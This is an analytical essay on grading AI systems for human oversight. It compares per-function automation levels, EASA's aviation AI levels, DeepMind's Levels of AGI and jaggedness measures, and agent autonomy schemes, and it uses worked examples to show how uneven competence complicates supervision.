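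| Analysis | Copies the number of patients and falls from each paper into a table, beside the passage it used | Medium |
| Decision | Proposes a few ways to select and combine the trials, from which the team chooses | Low (3) |
| Action | Emails the trials' authors for missing data once someone approves the message | Medium (5) |

The human criteria support most of these choices. Searching by hand would take weeks, so a high level of automation there saves a lot of work. One reason to leave judgments of trial quality to people is that junior researchers won't learn to make them without practice. Complacency is a worry at the analysis stage, because someone who has seen fifty correct rows may stop checking them against the papers. Among the secondary criteria, the harm a mistake can do matters most for the emails, because the team can add a missing paper later but can't take back a message.

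Setting a separate level for each function avoids much of the trouble that a single level causes for an uneven system, because the team can use the assistant for searching, where it excels, and judge the trials themselves.

Some invented figures show how much this can gain. Say the assistant handles a trial correctly 98% of the time when searching, 95% when copying figures, 70% when judging quality and 99% when acting. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them later, it gets all four stages right 65% of the time:

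$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 \times 0.99 \approx 0.65$$

If a person who is right 95% of the time takes over the judging, the result rises to 88%, even though the assistant still does the other three stages. The team needs to know only the assistant's average accuracy at each stage, which it can measure by testing, and doesn't have to predict which trials the assistant would misjudge.

A profile can also describe working arrangements that a single number can't. When Claude repaired Anthropic's broken pipeline but asked before deploying the fix, it had a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information and for choosing a repair, but Level 5 for deploying it.

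### Unevenness within a stage

The difficulty comes when the assistant's competence varies within a stage. Two of the trials might each have a table of results with one column for the drug and one for the placebo. The assistant copies the first table correctly. In the second, the columns are the other way round, and the assistant swaps the figures, so a drug that caused falls appears to have prevented them. Both papers involve the same task at the same stage, so they have the same level.

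At 95% accuracy, the assistant gets ten of the 200 papers wrong. If the analysis level is high, those errors go into the review, and if it is low, somebody has to check every paper. At six minutes each, that takes 20 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming correct figures. A level in between changes how many papers people check but doesn't help them pick the ones with errors. A spot check of 20 papers, for example, would find one of the ten errors on average.

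The team could divide analysis into smaller functions, with one level for tables, another for graphs and a third for running text. That would help if the assistant were much worse at graphs. But the swapped columns were in a table, and the assistant reads most tables well. Each division also leaves fewer test cases for estimating the assistant's reliability at each function.

Errors at one stage can also carry over into the next. The team decides how to combine the trials using the assistant's table, so if the figures are wrong, even an expert's careful decision may be a bad one. With a language model, the stages tend to overlap. A paper may report falls at one month, at six months, and only among patients who finished the course. An assistant that copies one of these figures has already made a decision that the team meant to make itself.

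Aircraft crews face a version of this problem when someone types a wrong number into a flight computer that is otherwise working perfectly. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites an Emirates airliner that struck its tail at Melbourne in March 2009 after a data entry error. A second pilot is supposed to catch such mistakes by checking the entry. But observers on ordinary flights found that crews commonly left out part of the check, usually without consequence, and the group questioned whether the check was a sufficient defense. The group notes that crews have good reason to trust the computer's stored routes, which are usually right. But crews can't tell from that record whether somebody selected the wrong route or typed the wrong weight.

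### Changing the level during the work

One remedy is adaptive automation, in which a function's level rises or falls while the system is running. For example, an air traffic system might take over routine handovers between sectors when a controller gets busy and give them back when traffic thins out.

Such a system needs a signal for when to switch, and researchers have mostly looked for one in the operator's condition. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the origins of adaptive automation alongside efforts to classify the "operator functional state", which means using measurements such as heart rate or brain activity to work out whether someone is overloaded or inattentive. Designers can also use simpler triggers, such as an engine failure or a drop in the operator's performance.

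A signal from the person isn't enough to set the level of automation for an uneven system, and could make matters worse. People are often busiest in unusual situations, where a system that learned from examples is likely to be weakest. If the level rises with workload alone, the machine takes on more of the work just when it is least reliable. The 2013 working group found that even conventional cockpit automation may reduce workload during much of normal flight but add to it in demanding situations.

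The research assistant needs a signal about its own local reliability. Let $p$ be the chance that it has copied a particular paper correctly, $c$ the cost of checking that paper, and $L$ the cost of an error that gets through. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

$$(1-p)L > c$$

Suppose a check takes six minutes and an undetected error adds five hours of work later. Checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 2%. A team that knows only the average error rate of 5% should check all 200 papers. If it had a trustworthy estimate for each paper, and 150 of them were below 2%, it could check the other 50 in five hours and miss fewer than three errors on average.

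So adaptive automation can handle unevenness within a stage, but only with a good estimate of $p$. The team might ask the model how confident it is, have it read each paper twice and look for disagreements, or run a program to check that the totals add up. None of these is sure to catch the swapped columns. The model may report high confidence in its mistake and repeat it on the second reading, and the totals will still add up with the columns swapped.

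Switching also adds work for the people involved, who have to know at each moment what the machine is doing and what they must do themselves. This is probably easier for the medical team, which can work through a list of flagged papers at its own pace, than for a pilot or controller, who must notice the change at once.

### The European AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its levels for AI on the four-stage model but gives each system a single level. Its March 2024 concept paper sets out six levels in three groups. The levels differ in what the system does and in how much authority the human user keeps, where authority is the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

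| Level | What the AI system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyze information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can check every decision and step in | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision, and can rearrange the division of tasks with the user | Partial |
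| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Software that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is at Level 1B. A system that lands the aircraft automatically but lets the pilot abandon the landing is at Level 2A. A virtual copilot that discusses the plan and shares out the work would be at Level 2B. A system that flies a fleet of drones is at Level 3A if one person watches over the fleet and ends a drone's flight when an alert comes in.

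The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is not entirely clear. In EASA's overview, the user carries out all the actions at Level 1. The detailed guidance allows some automatic action at Level 1, but it also places a system that carries out the user's decision at Level 2A. An applicant could reasonably argue for either level, although EASA advises assuming the higher one when in doubt.

Under EASA's classification, a system with several functions takes the highest level that any of its high-level tasks reaches. EASA says this level stays fixed, unlike automation levels, which can change during a flight. It also tells applicants not to divide a system into small functions when they classify it. For example, nobody expects a pilot to oversee the step that sharpens a camera image, so an applicant who rated that step separately could classify a simple landing aid as unsupervised.

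Labeling a whole system by its highest level is nearly the opposite of giving each function its own level, but EASA uses the label to help determine how much evidence a developer must provide. The highest level is a cautious choice for that purpose, because if a system usually gives advice but sometimes acts on its own, the developer has to justify letting it act. The same label would be little help to a pilot deciding which of the system's functions to watch.

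EASA handles uneven competence in other ways. Developers must define an operating domain for the system and a more detailed one for its machine-learning part. The detailed domain also guides what data they collect for training and testing. EASA says it will initially exclude machine-learning components from the two most critical classes of airborne equipment. It also notes that AI systems may be able to estimate the uncertainty of their outputs and send those estimates to a monitoring function, a kind of signal the research assistant lacked.

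EASA is still turning the scheme into regulation. On November 10, 2025, it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covered Levels 1 and 2, and that a second one, applying the framework to particular parts of aviation, would follow in 2026. A new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, came out on June 3, 2026 and extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12.

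EASA (2026) still called that draft a proposed issue in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The paper also includes a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyze information but don't interact directly with a user and aren't linked to a decision. American and European regulators also differ over vocabulary. EASA has called Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA advises against words like "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead people about what the system can do.

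In the same conference paper, EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also says that an AI tool an aviation organization uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if someone checks all its results fully and independently. If people rely on the results without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. By that rule, the medical team could use its assistant's table with little prior evidence of reliability if it checked all 200 papers, but would need much more evidence if it checked only 20.

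## Levels of AGI: rating a system by most of its tasks

The scales for cars and aircraft each cover one kind of work, but a language model may do many, from drafting contracts to repairing websites. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), therefore proposes rating AI systems on how well they do a wide range of tasks. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a series of levels. AGI here means, roughly, a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper takes the SAE driving levels as a precedent, but its main scale measures capability, while the driving levels divide work between the driver and the car.

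### Performance and generality

Each rating combines performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The same performance levels apply to both:

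| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
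| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system at Level 2 is a "Competent AGI", which Morris and colleagues consider closest to many earlier ideas of AGI. A general system at Level 5 is a superintelligence.

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, those are people who are literate and fluent in English. A system therefore can't get a high rating for translating Finnish by outperforming the general population, most of whom don't speak Finnish.

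The ratings cover what a system can do in principle, but a supervisor has to deal with the system as people use it, and they may get less from it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work.

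### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of the time were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1 (Emerging) overall.

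Morris and colleagues do not say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether any of them are mandatory.

The choice of share can matter enormously for an uneven system. Sort a system's percentile scores on $N$ tasks from best to worst, so that $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge p_{(N)}$. If the system has to reach a standard on a share $q$ of the tasks, its rating depends on a single score, the one in position $k$:

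$$\text{rating} = L\left(p_{(k)}\right), \qquad k = \lceil qN \rceil$$

Here $L$ turns a percentile into a level, and the brackets around $qN$ mean rounding up to a whole number.

Suppose two systems are tested on ten tasks. System A scores at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on eight tasks and at the 10th on the other two. System B scores at the 55th percentile on all ten. If "most" means 80%, each system's eighth-best score determines its level, so A is at Level 4 (Virtuoso) and B is at Level 2. If "most" means 90%, the ninth-best score determines the level, so A falls to Level 1 (Emerging) and B stays at Level 2, assuming that a skilled adult at the 10th percentile does at least as well as an unskilled person. No required share of tasks would put A at Level 2 or 3.

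A supervisor usually needs a floor, meaning a minimum standard that the work will meet on every task. A's floor is the 10th percentile and B's is the 55th, so A has a much lower floor despite its higher rating under the 80% rule. Morris and colleagues expect that reaching Expert AGI will probably reduce the risk of tasks being done incorrectly. That may be true on average, but A rates above Expert under the 80% rule and still does two tasks in ten worse than nearly nine out of ten skilled adults.

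Whether A or B is the better system to work with depends on what the supervisor knows. Someone who knows A's two weak tasks can do them personally and leave the other eight to a system that almost no skilled adult can match. Someone who doesn't know them has a system that will do badly on one task in five, and that person might well prefer B. Longer jobs make this worse. If a job combines three different tasks picked at random from the ten, the chance that it avoids both of A's weak ones is

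$$\frac{8}{10} \times \frac{7}{9} \times \frac{6}{8} \approx 0.47$$

so more than half of such jobs include at least one task that A does poorly.

Even B's floor doesn't show how reliable B is, because a percentile compares a system with people without measuring how often either makes mistakes. If skilled adults get a task wrong a third of the time, a system at the 55th percentile may do so almost as often. Each score is also an average over many examples of a task, so a minimum score across tasks doesn't guarantee that level of performance on every example. B could read most tables correctly and still swap the columns in a few, like the research assistant with its drug trials.

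The rating also depends on how testers count tasks. Suppose they divide each of A's eight strong tasks into three smaller ones, for example by testing contract law, tax law and family law separately, and leave the two weak tasks whole. A now passes 24 of 26 tasks, or 92%, and returns to Level 4 under the 90% rule without having changed. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the tasks is hard, which is one reason they don't propose a benchmark. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

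"Levels of AGI" accepts less than 100% because, although a system could in theory still fail some untried test, after enough testing the remaining failures will be too specialized or unusual to matter in practice. This is reasonable for a system whose failures get rarer and stranger as testing goes on. It is much less safe for a system with uneven competence, whose failures can turn up in ordinary work. For instance, the web pages with impossible chess positions came from a simple request that a tester could easily have missed.

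Morris and colleagues do not expect a single rating to be enough. They ask developers to describe a system's mix of performance levels in its model card, the document that accompanies a model's release, so that users and policymakers understand how uneven the system is likely to be. This description would help a supervisor far more than the overall level, because it would list A's two weak tasks.

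### The autonomy that capability unlocks

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale. Its six levels describe how a person and an AI system work together. For each one they estimate which ratings "unlock" it, meaning that people could successfully use a system that way:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Rating at which it is likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None needed |
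| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent Narrow |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert Narrow or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert Narrow or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the work | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

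(The word "Expert" names both the third performance level and the fourth autonomy level, which is unfortunate.)

Unlocking a level makes it available, but not necessarily the right choice. A school may want pupils to write essays without AI, however good the software is. A company may use one system at different levels in different settings. Designers and users choose among the unlocked levels, considering safety and other factors. Separating what a machine is able to do from what it is allowed to do improves on a single ladder that combines them. Later work on agents goes further and names the levels after the user's role.

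General systems unlock some autonomy levels at lower ratings than narrow ones. A narrow system probably has to be Expert before people will use it as a consultant, while a general system need only be Emerging. This is because a general system's competence is uneven. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those tasks. A narrow system is rated on the one thing it does, so it has no other tasks where it might exceed its rating.

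The argument is sound within its limits, and Anthropic's experience fits it. In August, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research under human supervision, which is close to autonomy Level 4. Anthropic had to find enough work that Claude could lead, but it didn't first have to show that Claude was at the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks.

But the argument depends on someone knowing which tasks a system does well. Two systems can both be Emerging AGIs and be strong at different things, and the rating doesn't distinguish them. A user who consults a system on its weak subjects gets bad advice, even though the system is rated good enough to consult. Unless users can predict whether a system will succeed at a given task, a lower threshold for general systems exposes them to its weaknesses as well as letting them use its strengths.

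The problem changes as autonomy rises. A person who uses a system as a consultant picks each question and can learn which ones to avoid, but a fully autonomous agent picks its own next steps and may move from a task it does well to one it does badly that nobody chose to delegate. Morris and colleagues partly anticipate this. They think the three highest autonomy levels may work well only if the system has certain "metacognitive" abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help, and their definition of an Agent assumes it has them.

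This makes the system, rather than the user, responsible for knowing its limits. It also makes some weaknesses much more serious than others. If one of System A's two weak tasks is composing music, a company that doesn't need music isn't affected. If it is recognizing when to ask for help, A can't safely work unsupervised on any of the other nine tasks. A rule that only counts tasks gives both cases the same rating. Requiring a few specific abilities would fix this, and Morris and colleagues raise that possibility without settling it.

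### Separate dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each agent a profile on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far it acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, and counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Each runs from 0 to 5, and they rate four systems as examples:

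| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's robotaxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The robotaxi is above Claude on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, so neither is more advanced overall, and they need different rules. The car can injure people directly, but a transport regulator can cover everything it does, whereas a general agent may cause problems in many sectors at once. An agent's profile also depends on how people have set it up. Giving the same model a web browser or access to a company's accounts can immediately raise its efficacy, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest regularly reassessing agents in the settings where people use them.

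They also object that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general, even though generality comes in degrees. Their own scale has five levels above zero: one task, a group of closely related tasks, several different domains, most human cognitive domains, and all of them.

This is a finer measure of breadth, but it has the same problem with "most". Suppose the ten tasks in the example are ten domains that cover all human cognitive work. System A masters eight of them, a majority, so it is at generality Level 4. System B reaches Level 5, if matching the median skilled adult counts as being able to do a task. B now ranks above A, the reverse of their order on Morris and colleagues' scale under the 80% rule. The orders differ because the generality scale rewards breadth and Morris and colleagues' scale mainly rewards how well a system performs, so neither is wrong. But a supervisor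 still can't tell from A's Level 4 rating which two domains it hasn't mastered.

This kind of profile is better at showing how much harm a failure could do than where one will happen. Waymo's four numbers are a good reason to regulate its cars more strictly than a chatbot, but they include no information about how the cars handle highway work zones.

### Gates that every kind of test must pass

A scheme can also refuse to let strengths make up for weaknesses. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result. If $\mathcal{B}_f$ is the collection of test batteries in family $f$, and $F(\pi, B)$ is the score of system $\pi$ on battery $B$, then

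$$F_f(\pi) = \inf_{B \in \mathcal{B}_f} F(\pi, B)$$

where "inf" means the lowest value. A system reaches a level $\ell$ only if it passes a gate in every family:

$$F_f(\pi) \ge \theta_{f,\ell} \quad \text{for all } f$$

The threshold $\theta_{f,\ell}$ can differ between families, and the system must still pass after testers make controlled changes to the tests and conditions. If we treat each of the ten tasks as a family and keep the same percentile thresholds as before, System A is at Level 1 and System B is at Level 2. These ratings don't depend on how we define "most", and dividing A's strong tasks into smaller ones can't raise its level.

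This comes closest to the floor that a supervisor needs, but one low family score lowers the whole rating, even if that family has nothing to do with the work. A hospital that wants a system to summarize scans gains nothing from learning that the system is at Level 1 because of poor tool use. Chojecki is right to treat the full list of family scores as primary and any single number as optional, because the hospital can then look up the scores it cares about.

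The worst result is also only the worst found so far. Adding a test battery to a family can lower a system's score but never raise it, so a barely tested system can look better than a thoroughly tested one.

Chojecki argues that testers don't need to run every possible battery, because results on some can stand in for results on their neighbors. The condition is that scores change smoothly, so that for some constant $L$ and a distance $d$ between batteries,

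$$|F(\pi, B) - F(\pi, B')| \le L \cdot d(B, B')$$

This condition is hard to use for uneven systems. Arithmetic problems with and without the remark about small kiwis look similar, but models' scores on them were far apart. Chojecki measures distance by comparing patterns of scores, so two tests that look alike can be far apart. The kiwi result therefore doesn't contradict the mathematics, but a tester who can't judge the distance by reading the tests has to run both. The scheme is so far a theoretical proposal, and Chojecki analyzes no data from real systems.

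### An AGI score built from ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this standard into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence, and measure them by adapting tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

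GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned all ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge and seven for reasoning about new problems. It earned six for hearing and speech, and four each for vision, working memory and recalling what it knew without making things up. It earned three for speed and none for storing new long-term memories.

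Newer models have replaced GPT-5, but its results show why the separate scores are more useful than the total. The memory tests check, among other things, whether a system keeps to a correction over time without a reminder. A supervisor who saw GPT-5's zero on these tests could expect to correct the same mistake again the next day, and could write the correction into the standing instructions instead. The supervisor couldn't learn this from the total of 57, because a system that scored 5.7 in every area would have the same total.

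Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He replaces it with a family of averages. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a setting $p$,

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

This is the ordinary average at $p = 1$. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. It becomes the geometric mean at $p = 0$ (as a limit), the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and the lowest score alone as $p$ approaches $-\infty$. Fourati's overall measure is the average of these values between $p = -1$ and $p = 1$. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

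The setting determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the percentiles in the ten-task example as scores, System B gets 55 at every setting. System A gets 81 from the ordinary average, 63 from the geometric mean and 36 from the harmonic mean, so their ranking flips somewhere between the last two. Fourati considers rating a system by its lowest score alone too strict to be practical, because the system could improve at nine abilities out of ten without its rating changing.

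His measure reflects imbalance better than a plain average, but its exact values deserve little weight. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean, even though the number would still be negligible as a level of ability. A total that penalizes unevenness also doesn't show which ability is weak, so someone who reads "24%" knows that something is badly wrong but has to go back to the ten scores to find out what.

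The ten scores also have limits. They measure basic mental abilities, not occupational skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the total doesn't directly predict automation. For example, a manager can't tell from a working memory score whether a system can handle insurance claims.

### Google DeepMind's later framework

Google DeepMind's later work has moved toward profiles. In the 2026 paper that introduced the jaggedness index, Morris and colleagues describe generality as a measurable floor of ability, above which a system may have spikes in some abilities while others lag. If human scores follow a normal distribution, System A scores about 1.44 on their index and System B scores 0.

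They also discuss what the entries in a profile should be. A theory of cognition gives a manageable ten to twenty categories, but success on them may not carry over to real work. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier for users to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 of them. A short list hides important weaknesses in averages, but a list detailed enough to show every weakness would be too long for anyone to take in or to fit on a model card.

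Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, chose ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The authors include Morris and Shane Legg, who both worked on the Levels of AGI. They would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tests, have outsiders check the results, and report for each faculty the percentage of people that the system outperforms. They describe three kinds of profile:

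- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work.
- A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real settings.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

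The new rule replaces the "most" in the 2023 rule with "all", which is a clear improvement for a supervisor. If the ten tasks were the ten faculties, System A would have the first kind of profile and System B the second, however strong A was in its other faculties.

The comparison group has also changed, from people with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. The wider group makes sense for faculties such as attention, which everyone has, but percentiles from the two scales are not interchangeable. For example, a system that solves legal problems better than half of all adults could still be worse at it than most lawyers.

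A system's competence could still be uneven within a faculty. Testers would combine many reasoning tasks into one score, so a system could score well while failing one type of reasoning problem. Burnell and colleagues also warn that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with many steps. They want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. For decisions about deployment, they consider it "absolutely critical" to test the system on the actual workflow too, because the link between the ten faculties and real work still needs evidence.

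Many of the tests don't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a Google contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps. One is metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking. This gap is a problem for the autonomy scale, because its upper levels rely on systems to ask for help when they need it.

### Critics of AGI rankings

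Some critics object to the concept of AGI itself. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term creates an "illusion of consensus", because people use it as if they agreed on its meaning when they don't. They also describe a "generality debt", which developers incur when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks and the variety of data a system accepts. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one grand one.

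The second complaint applies strongly to oversight. A hospital, a bank and a school need different things from a system, so someone has to decide what counts as good enough in each. A general rating can tempt people to skip that decision. The first complaint applies less to Morris and colleagues, who compared nine definitions of AGI before proposing their own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with avoiding that problem.

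Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is more concerned with who sets the threshold. He examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and finds that rival definitions give different verdicts on the same evidence. A definition based on task performance could support the claim. The Levels of AGI could not, and neither could the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. He argues that more evidence about capabilities won't settle this, because the definitions measure different things. So he would ask of any definition who wrote it, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result and who may revise it. (He chose and scored the definitions himself, and presents the method as a proposal that others still have to test.)

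"Levels of AGI" doesn't define "most", so whoever chooses between 80% and 90% of tasks as the threshold decides whether System A is rated Virtuoso or Emerging. If a contract or regulation depended on the rating, the company selling System A would have a strong interest in that choice. Google DeepMind builds the kind of system that its scale rates, which is itself a reason for someone else to choose the threshold and the task list.

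The best defense of the levels is that they are mainly for communication. Morris and colleagues offer theirs as a common language for comparing models and discussing risks and progress, and it clarifies what people mean quite well. For example, two researchers argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Both used the word "AGI", but on the scale the researchers meant Emerging AGI and OpenAI meant something closer to Virtuoso AGI, so both could be right about the same chatbot.

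That defense works better for general discussion than for oversight. An executive or journalist may reasonably want one word for how far the technology has come, but someone who has to decide what to check needs the scores behind that word. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that providers should report performance by category of task, so that each organization can weight the results to match its own work. With such a report, a firm whose work fell entirely within System A's eight strong tasks could use A with confidence, and a firm that mostly needed the other two would know not to use it, whatever A's level.

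Developers have been slow to supply this information. In January 2026, more than two years after the request for model cards that show the mixture of levels, Morris and colleagues wrote that jaggedness "is not yet measured".

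## Agent autonomy levels: permission kept apart from capability

A developer can decide how much of a task an agent may do without asking, even if they can't tell how well the agent will do it. Several recent schemes for AI agents use levels to record that decision, while the Levels of AGI measure ability.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. The user may be a person or another AI system. By this definition, a weak agent that does a simple job unattended has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it does thousands of sums unsupervised.

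### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. To show that the level is a choice, they keep the model, its tools and its computer fixed and give the model the same request at all five levels. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

1. Operator: The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps along the way. It suggests search queries, summarizes a report at the click of a button and offers code completions when the user starts analyzing a dataset.
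2. Collaborator: The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for instance if it starts citing papers that don't exist.
3. Consultant: The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit the work directly.
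4. Approver: The agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: The agent does everything, including the finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but can't redirect it.

The user is a consultant to a Level 3 agent and an approver for a Level 4 agent, a difference that is easy to miss. Before writing a report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a Level 4 agent picks a casual, bulleted format and asks the user to confirm it.

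Feng and colleagues think Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and Level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it could be useful in closed simulations, or where the material is so complex that a user who stepped in would add errors.

### Certificates and how to test for them

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can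 change a database.

To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a threshold $T$, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4, and then becomes more involved in each later round until the agent succeeds. If $s_i(\ell)$ is its score on task $i$ with the help a user gives at level $\ell$, its level is

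$$\ell^* = \max\{\ell : s_i(\ell) \ge T \text{ for every task } i\}$$

An agent that does nine tasks alone but needs a collaborator for the tenth is therefore at Level 2. This rule is cautious for an uneven system, but the certificate would not show which task the agent needed help with.

The test also makes an agent's level depend on its capability, which the scheme was meant to exclude. An agent that often fails and never stops to ask gets a low level because it needs a lot of help, but in use it would carry on alone like a Level 5 agent. A certifier would have to check separately that the agent stops when it should. Most evaluations of autonomy have the same problem because they still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

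Feng and colleagues point out another limit of autonomy levels. An agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click. Requiring approval reduces the risk only if the user might refuse.

### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that the user roles come with no procedure for assessing an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. They work at ExxonMobil, where they needed a scheme that risk advisers and lawyers could apply as well as engineers. Theirs has one scale for capability and another for permission:

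| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or reason simply when called | Carry out a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out multi-step work under supervision |
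| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Make and carry out decisions within policies set beforehand |

At A3, a person must approve the agent's actions unless there is a way to reverse them or limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3.

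Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which determines the highest permission level it can have, so a C3 system can have at most A3. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system before anyone uses it.

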